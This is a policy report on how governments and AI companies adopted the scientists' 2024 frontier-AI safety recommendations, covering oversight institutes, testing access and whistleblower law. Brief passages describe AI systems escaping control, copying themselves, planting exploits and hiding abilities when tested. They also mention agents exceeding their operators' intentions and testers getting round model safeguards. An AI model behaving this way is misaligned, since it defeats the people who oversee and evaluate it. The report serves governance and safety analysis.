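# What Became of the AI Safety Recommendations Scientists Made to Governments and Developers, 2023–2026

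## What did the scientists recommend, and how can adoption be measured?

Since 2023, prominent computer scientists have published a series of statements on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and what governments and companies should do about them. They are mainly concerned about extreme harm, such as AI helping a terrorist make a pandemic virus or shut down a power grid, or AI escaping human control altogether. One statement is a single sentence long, while others propose laws, public institutions and research spending. Over the same years, governments have passed laws on AI, founded bodies to test it and in some cases scrapped their own rules, and AI companies have written safety policies. Whether these actions count as adopting the scientists' recommendations depends heavily on how each recommendation was worded.

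### The 2024 paper

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published one of the fullest sets of recommendations, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. They argued that AI was advancing much faster than anyone's ability to make it safe, and set out what governments and companies should do. *Science* published a revised and expanded version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (the 2024 paper), on 20 May 2024, the day before the second summit opened in Seoul.

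The October text has 24 authors and the 2024 paper 25. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Others come from outside the field, among them the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics who died before the *Science* version appeared. Four work at Chinese universities. Some declared ties to industry or government: Shai Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Hadfield advised OpenAI until 2023, and David Krueger worked that year for the British government's AI task force. The University of Oxford, in its press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, called the paper the first agreement on policy priorities by such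 a large and international group of experts, though the paper does not show how many others in the field agree.

Bengio and colleagues began their case with the speed of AI progress. In 2019 GPT-2, an early language model, could not reliably count to ten. Four years later AI systems were writing software and giving advice on intellectual topics. Technology companies had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, and developers were already using AI to help program its successors. The scientists asked readers to take seriously the possibility that general-purpose systems would outperform people in many critical fields in the 2020s or 2030s.

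Companies were also building systems that plan and act by themselves, and nobody knew how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. A system given the wrong goals, maliciously or by accident, might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers worldwide, or plant security holes in software to exploit later. Humans could also lose control without any system scheming against them. A company or an army that pays people to check its AI's decisions may lose to a rival that doesn't, so competition alone could lead people to hand important decisions to machines.

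The paper argued that present and future harms often share mechanisms and remedies, so work on one helps with the other. It was answering the objection that much of this had not happened, while AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people. It added that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI. In the Oxford release, Russell answered the complaint that regulation stifles innovation by saying that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do.

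Most of the demands concern only the frontier, which the 2024 paper equates with "the few most powerful systems". The authors wanted governments to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic work from undue bureaucracy. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Legislators need a test that is easier to apply than "most capable", and they usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, but it doesn't measure the model's ability. A fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and it can miss a dangerous model that a clever team trained with less compute.

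### The demands, one by one

In plain words, the 2024 paper contains twelve demands that someone can compare with what later happened.

1. Governments should have national oversight bodies with technical expertise, the authority to act fast and far more money than almost any existing plan gave them. The Oxford release compares the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million a year with the $6.7 billion of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.
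2. Regulators should require protection for whistleblowers, the people inside a company who report dangers or wrongdoing.
3. Regulators should require companies to report incidents involving their AI systems.
4. Developers should register key information about their frontier models and the data sets behind them, and keep doing so throughout a model's life.
5. Governments should monitor the development of models and the use of supercomputers.
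6. Developers should give outside auditors deep access from the start of a model's development. The auditors should be able to work on site, with white-box access (to the model's internal workings as well as its outputs) and fine-tuning access (permission to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss).
7. Developers should have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work this way.
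8. The law should hold frontier developers and owners accountable for harm from their models that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
9. Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt development and deployment if worrying abilities appear.
10. Governments should also be ready to require security for those systems that can withstand hackers working for a state.
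11. Until regulation is complete, major AI companies should publish if-then commitments: the specific safety measures they will take if their models show specific dangerous abilities. The commitments should be detailed, and independent experts should scrutinise them.
12. Major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

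Some of these recommendations are much easier to check than others. One-third is a specific figure, but checking it requires budgets that companies may not publish. "Far greater funding" has no threshold, and the comparison with the medicines regulator shows only the intended order of magnitude. Governments "must be prepared to" act on licences, halts and security, so a government can meet this recommendation by having the legal power and the means to use it, even if it has never stopped a model.

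### What changed between October 2023 and May 2024

Much is the same in both versions, including the one-third share, the test for liability, the if-then commitments and the standard of security against state hackers. The differences matter because many government measures that came close to the October wording fall well short of the later wording.

| Subject | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
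| Oversight bodies | Technical expertise and authority to act swiftly | The same, with far greater funding |
| Registration | "Model registration" | Key information on models and data sets, throughout the life cycle |
| Testing | Regulators' access to advanced systems before deployment | On-site, white-box and fine-tuning access for outside auditors from the start of development |
| Burden of proof | No explicit demand | On the developer, through safety cases |
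| Timing of rules | Standards that depend on a model's capabilities | Rules that take effect automatically at capability milestones |
| Emergency powers | License and pause development | License and halt development, halt deployment, restrict AI's autonomy in key roles in society |

The recommendation on testing changed most between the October text and the 2024 version. Letting a government agency put questions to a finished model two weeks before release would more or less satisfy the October text. It would miss nearly everything in the 2024 wording: auditors present in the company, access to the model's internals, freedom to retrain it and, above all, an early start. The October text already gave a reason for going further, which was that developers discover some of a model's abilities only during training or well after release.

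Under a safety-case regime, a model may not go ahead until its developer has shown that the risk is acceptable, whereas a testing regime lets it go ahead unless somebody finds a problem. The idea predates the 2024 paper. In the same month as the paper's first version, scientists from China and the West met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and six of the paper's authors signed the resulting statement. The signatories wanted developers of the most advanced models to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross certain red lines. The full text is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The 2024 paper's recommendations were closer to that position than the first version's.

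Automatic triggers were meant to secure agreement among people who disagree about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Those who expect it late have little reason to accept heavy rules now, but they give up little by agreeing to strict requirements that apply only once models reach a given level of ability and that relax if progress slows. Someone has to notice when a model reaches that level, and by 2026 this had become harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, treats models that can tell when they are being tested, and may then understate their harmful abilities, as a practical problem for safety testing. Triggers therefore depend on how much access auditors have, which makes the sixth demand more important than its place in the list suggests.

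### Related statements

Many of the same people signed other statements before and after the 2024 paper.

- March 2023: In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, the signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and liability.
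- May 2023: Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed one sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The wording is in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
- October 2023: At the first of the International Dialogues, participants asked for mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold, monitoring of large data centres, independent audits and one third of AI research budgets for safety.
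- March 2024: The second Dialogue, in Beijing, produced a list of red lines. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), participants wanted to prohibit AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.
- September 2024: In Venice the Dialogues turned to enforcement. The statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would oblige frontier developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines.
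- April 2025: More than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on shared priorities for safety research, the Singapore Consensus, as *Strengthening global AI Safety* recounts. The contributors to the 2026 edition describe it as "not a policy document", although seven of the 14 members of its steering committee are authors of the 2024 paper.
- July 2025: At the Shanghai Dialogue, scientists called for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's recap of that month's World AI Conference.
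- September 2025: Signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left the exact rules to negotiation, as Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* points out.
- October 2025: Hinton and a very mixed group of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They also made strong public support a condition, and more than 134,000 people have signed.
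- April 2026: The London Dialogue dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Participants asked for testing before release, and for delays where necessary, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", in the text that Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces.
- July 2026: A gathering of Nobel laureates issued the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026). They wanted developers to be liable for their models' adherence to published principles, and no fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and halt it.
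- July 2026: Researchers at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- October 2026: About 400 researchers, with Hinton and Bengio among them, called for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters (2026), in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. They wanted hacking-capable models cut off from the internet by default, as Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reported, and Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, described a push to make AI breaches public.

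These texts differ greatly in how easily they can be put into practice. No official can implement a "global priority", and it would be hard to tell when one had failed to. A ban on superintelligence is clear enough, but the proposal doesn't specify who decides whether scientists agree. The 2024 paper is more useful for measuring adoption because most of its demands specify who should act and what they should do. The other statements matter most where their signatories went further, as in London, where they asked for legal obligations on a subject that companies had until then handled largely through promises.

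### Measuring adoption

A five-level scale describes how far a government or company has gone with a recommendation.

| Level | What counts |
|---|---|
| Binding and in force | A law or regulation that already applies, with consequences for those who break it |
| Enacted but not yet in force | A law that has passed but whose duties start at a later date |
| Voluntary | A promise, agreement or practice that the company can end without breaking the law |
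| Proposed only | A bill, draft or official plan |
| No action | None of the above |

Reversals need a separate mark. On the scale alone, a government that adopts a rule and repeals it a year later gets the same "no action" rating as one that never tried.

The order of the levels follows the scientists' preference. Russell described the 2024 paper as a call for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". If-then commitments are an exception because the scientists asked companies to make them voluntarily as a stopgap. Those commitments should therefore be judged on whether they have enough detail, whether outsiders have examined them and whether the company keeps them. The request for a one-third share of research spending is also addressed to those who control the budgets, and a company could meet it without a law.

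Besides legal force, a measure can be judged on its scope and on how closely it follows the wording of the recommendation. Scope means which developers, models and countries the measure covers, and whether it covers models that a company uses internally but has not released. A measure that addresses the right subject but falls short of what the scientists recommended counts as partial adoption, even if its penalties are strict.

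A hypothetical law shows how far legal force and scope can diverge from closeness to the original recommendation. Suppose a parliament requires every company that trains a model above a certain amount of compute to test it for dangerous abilities before release and send the government a two-page summary of the results. A company that fails to file pays a fine of $50 million. The law took effect last year and covers every frontier developer that does business in the country. It scores highest on legal force, and its scope is broad. But the sixth demand in the 2024 paper was for outside auditors with deep access from the start of development. Under this law, the company chooses and runs the tests itself, no outsider looks inside the model or retrains it, and testing isn't required until development is nearly over. The law therefore scores low on closeness and is a partial adoption at best.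 A newspaper could truthfully report that the country had made safety testing mandatory, and a reader who knew the 2024 paper would wrongly conclude that the country had adopted its sixth demand.

Suppose that one developer in the same country invites an independent team to examine each new model from the first day of training, with full access to its internal workings and permission to fine-tune it, but can withdraw the invitation at any time. This is very close to what the scientists described, but it is voluntary and covers only one company. Averaging the three points would give the law and the invitation similar middling scores, even though the law does not provide access and the invitation may not last.

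## Did governments build institutions that can oversee frontier AI?

In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues called for national oversight bodies with technical expertise, the authority to act swiftly, the means to help bring about international agreements, and far more funding and talent than planned. They were unsure whether governments could build the necessary expertise quickly, which was one of their reasons for putting the burden of proof on developers. Britain built a good deal of that expertise within three years but gave its experts no legal power over developers. The European Union (EU) agreed on legal powers first and hired experts afterwards.

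### Britain: expertise without power

The British government created a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes AISI as the first state body in the world devoted to the safety of advanced AI. AISI's main job is to test new models before and after release.

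In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. They told Parliament that the new name better described what the staff had always worked on (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). They listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said that bias and freedom of speech were matters for others. All the listed dangers involve people misusing AI, whereas the 2024 paper gave equal weight to AI that escapes human control. AISI did not drop that subject. In January 2026 a minister told MPs that it was also researching how to build systems that are reliable and aligned with human values (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

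There is good evidence that AISI has expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with drawing leading researchers into government for less than companies pay. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted beyond their operators' intentions in several companies' tests and in one of AISI's, where staff had deliberately given the agents internet access. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI had stopped all relevant work, investigated and published the results. AISI now monitors its tests in real time and restricts internet access more tightly.

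Funding has grown too. AISI put its budget at £66 million a year in 2025, and in October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The annual increase depends on how many years the £120 million has to cover. Even if AISI spent it all in one year, its budget would be less than a twentieth of the US medicines regulator's $6.7 billion. The same package includes a government laboratory for AI and biosecurity, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that any British regulator of frontier AI would have to oversee.

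AISI's authority has hardly changed since 2023. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI judged likely to help people build weapons of mass destruction. The minister replied that AI should be regulated at the point of use and referred to sector-specific laws (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under that approach a regulator can act against a hospital or bank that uses AI badly, but its rules may never apply to the company that trained the model.

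Ministers had planned to go further. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies building the most powerful models. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reports that the government later told a Commons committee it would put AISI on a statutory footing. When the Tony Blair Institute published *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, press reports described a bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety promises legally binding. Rough found that the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it a power to make AI safety regulations, intended mainly for illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power.

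### The United States: two bodies and a classified test

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. The institute worked through voluntary agreements with developers.

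In June 2025 the Trump administration converted the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as part of a wider policy change. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a move away from censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. The institute's work changed less than the official language about it. CAISI kept the job of running voluntary, unclassified evaluations of models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks. It also became the industry's main federal contact for testing and began assessing foreign AI systems. Like its predecessor, it cannot require developers to hand over a model or block a model's release.

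In June 2026, President Trump's executive order 14409 gave the most sensitive part of the work to the intelligence services. Under the order, a small group of national security officials builds a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

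Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement in detail. One official both writes and marks the test, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake, and there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from AI developers, check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. Secrecy has some justification, since a published test of hacking ability could help both attackers and developers who want to train their models to pass it, but it leaves outsiders with little to judge by. Two months after the order, Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reported that many details of the process were still confidential.

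The United States therefore has a civilian body, CAISI, for open testing and standards, and a security agency, the NSA, that makes the formal decision on cyber capabilities. The NSA has deep hacking expertise and access to secret intelligence, which CAISI could not easily match. However, the order covers only cyber capabilities, developers take part voluntarily, and the NSA can name a model as dangerous but cannot keep it off the market. This falls well short of the authority that the scientists had in mind.

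### The EU AI Office: power first

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in early 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

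Of the bodies discussed here, only the AI Office meets the demand for authority, because its powers are binding and in force. It is less clear whether it can act *swiftly*, since the Act allows for a round of dialogue with the developer before the Commission requests access to a model or changes to it. It is also unclear whether the Office has enough expertise. The Commission planned for 140 staff when it set out the Office's structure in May 2024, and it reported more than 125 in 2025. But only one of the original five units was devoted to AI safety, while others promoted AI research and its use in industry.

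| Body | Resources, with dates | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff (2025); an additional £120 million (October 2026) | None |
| US CAISI | $10 million a year (2024, before the conversion) | None |
| US National Security Agency | Classified | Decides which models count as "covered" (June 2026); developers take part voluntarily |
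| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025) | Documents, access, evaluations, restrictions and fines (August 2026) |

### The international network

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run joint tests and compared methods, which is useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they set up the test differently. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year.

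The 2024 paper called for institutions that could facilitate both agreements and partnerships, to keep countries from racing one another. The network is a partnership among technical staff, and its members can't commit their governments to limits on AI. China, the only serious rival to the United States at the frontier, does not belong to it. The network is voluntary and partial on the adoption scale.

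### *Guardrails for growth*

The most detailed official account of what the British model lacks came from Parliament. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has eleven MPs from three parties and a Labour chair, Liam Byrne. In October 2026 it opened a long-term inquiry by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). AISI appeared on the last panel of the day. In a September letter, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) had complained that a July request to meet AISI was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

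The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted the government to protect AISI's access to talent. They also pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI. They wrote that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps, nearly all of which correspond to something in the 2024 paper.

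| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest demand in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Governments set the risk thresholds for safety cases |
| No statutory power to obtain access to models | Outside auditors get white-box and fine-tuning access from the start of development |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Experts and outside auditors assess safety cases |
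| Too little control over training, containment and a company's own use of unreleased models | Power to license and halt development |
| No proof of safety before release | Safety cases |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Mandatory incident reporting |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Power to halt development and deployment |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | No direct counterpart; access controls come closest |
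| Inadequate liability and redress | Legal accountability for foreseeable and preventable harm |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Mandatory whistleblower protection |

Only the gap on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, has no clear counterpart. Once thousands of people have copied such a model, its developer cannot switch it off as it could a model running on its own servers. The MPs noted that Chinese developers in particular are releasing open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. Conversely, none of the ten headings covers registering models, monitoring supercomputers or the share of research money that goes to safety.

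Two and a half years after the 2024 paper, an all-party committee thus listed as missing most of what the scientists had asked governments to put into law. The MPs proposed five approaches that would work together: targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Not all of the committee's recommendations would be carried out through AISI. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already found a related problem in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), said that many regulators had a part in tackling AI harms but no single body coordinated them.

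The government had published no formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* by early December 2026. Select committees normally expect one within two months, which would mean January 2027. Before the report came out, Narayan (2026) had written to Byrne that ministers were examining how existing institutions should respond and were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which commits them to nothing. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control, and said he wanted a deal among the G20 countries in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). AISI said there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the committee has asked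 for evidence on how to secure a convention. But a G20 deal would not by itself give AISI or any other British body the right to examine a model.

### Should the testers have the power to compel?

There is a serious case for keeping a body like AISI out of regulation. A company that hands over an unreleased model reveals trade secrets and weaknesses, and it may be more open with researchers who can't fine it. The researchers themselves may prefer science to enforcement. Ministers cite AISI's testing of more than 30 models as evidence that close collaboration works, and the Tony Blair Institute also argued for keeping AISI a technical body. A company that disliked British demands could also release its model in Britain late or not at all, since most leading developers, as the Commons committee acknowledged, are American or Chinese and beyond the reach of British law.

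Critics reply that goodwill is a poor basis for a safety system. In 2024 MPs were worried that AISI had reportedly failed to get some models for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, wrote that its access has been under threat. Access alone may not be enough either. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that the company had gone ahead with the release regardless. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The release was not necessarily reckless, since testers find some weaknesses in almost every model and a developer can fix the worst of them first. But the decision was Anthropic's alone. AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk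 but cannot make it do so, as Ritchie pointed out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

Enforcement powers could go to a separate body rather than AISI. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). AISI could then remain a research organisation, which would resolve the worry about recruitment but only part of the worry about trust. If AISI passes its findings to the regulator, companies have the same reason to be guarded as if AISI could fine them itself, and a company legally compelled to give access may show inspectors no more than the law requires. Supporters of the present system would have to show that this loss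 of candour is worse than having no power to compel access. There is little evidence either way so far, because the EU AI Office, the obvious test case, has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026.

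## Can employees of AI companies report dangers without losing their jobs?

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require protection for whistleblowers, but did not specify whom or what it should cover. Those details matter more in AI than in most industries. Unlike a bank employee who finds that the bank is hiding losses, an employee who thinks her AI company is about to release a model that could help someone make a virus may have no crime to report, because releasing such a model is legal in most places.

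### Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in 2024. The company wanted him to promise never to criticise it, and he refused, although this put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and the law would have given him little help. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks).

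In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity. The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked companies for four commitments:

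- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter, so it is the best available guide to what the 2024 paper's brief demand might mean in practice. However, the letter's signatories wanted companies to make promises, whereas the paper called for rules from regulators.

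OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee, both inside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, the Press Herald (2024) reported. They could make that complaint because federal rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting to the SEC, but no comparable rule covered warnings about a dangerous model.

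### California's SB 53, step by step

SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. Its protections depend on who is reporting and what they report.

Any employee of a frontier developer is protected when reporting a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself. Only "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", are protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could take this group to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. Contractors are not protected in either case, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Staff at some companies may also be unprotected, because in January 2026 the institute could identify only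 OpenAI and xAI as developers publicly known to have passed the law's compute threshold.

To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

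These conditions exclude some very serious dangers. Suppose an engineer learns that a new model could help a criminal gang carry out cyberattacks costing $5 billion. The danger is not a "catastrophic risk" under the law, whatever its size, because people would be directing the attacks. She might still be protected if her company had published a safety framework promising to guard against such attacks and then ignored it. Large developers must follow their own frameworks, and any employee can report a breach, so staff can report more when their company has promised more in public. False statements about catastrophic risk and failures to report incidents also count as breaches.

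The law protects reports made to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The institute warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law gives no explicit protection to someone who goes to the press or an outside safety group, even in an emergency.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief the board every quarter. But nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to work out who made the report, which may not be difficult if only a few people can use the channel.

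An employee whose company punishes her for a report can sue for damages, ask a court to order the company to stop, and recover her legal fees if she wins. She must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Shifting the burden of proof matters because employers rarely give a report as the reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues note that retaliation is hard to prove in such a case. The state can also fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a company with more than $500 million in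 annual revenue, a possible lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent than a $10,000 fine.

SB 53 also bans contracts that stop employees from making protected reports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) describes the ban as covering company rules and policies too. The ban would have done little to help Kokotajlo, who wanted to be free to speak to the public.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators amended the bill late in its passage, narrowing who was eligible for protection and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. The state's previous bill, SB 1047, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

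### Other laws and the federal bill

New York's general labour law is broader than SB 53 because it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Illinois's Whistleblower Act has had a similar standard since 2025, mainly for employees. New frontier AI laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, take effect in January 2027 and will add duties that employees can report violations of.

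The European Union still ties protection to breaches of law, but under its AI Act, neglecting a danger is more often a breach. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who sees her company neglect one can report it as a breach. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the Act. It protects contractors and, unlike SB 53, relatives who suffer retaliation. It also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent or if the authorities fail to act in time. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. But most frontier developers employ most of their staff in the United States, where the directive is of little use.

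Since the late 1990s, Britain has protected workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if it breaks no law. Workers cannot sign this right away in a contract, and a tribunal can award them unlimited compensation. This matters for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. But no British regulator is responsible for frontier AI, so a worker who has already reported a danger to her employer has no obvious official to tell.

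Congress has before it a stronger proposal than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Congress had not voted on either version by late August, and there was no sign of a vote by early December. Grassley's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

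| Law | Protects reports of dangers that break no law? | Contractors? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only catastrophic risks, and only from covered employees | No | In force |
| New York labour law | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes | Mostly not | In force |
| EU directive and AI Act | Mostly not, but the Act makes neglect of systemic risks a breach | Yes | In force |
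| UK employment law | Yes, dangers to health or safety | Some | In force |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | In the defence-bill version | Proposed |

### What companies promise

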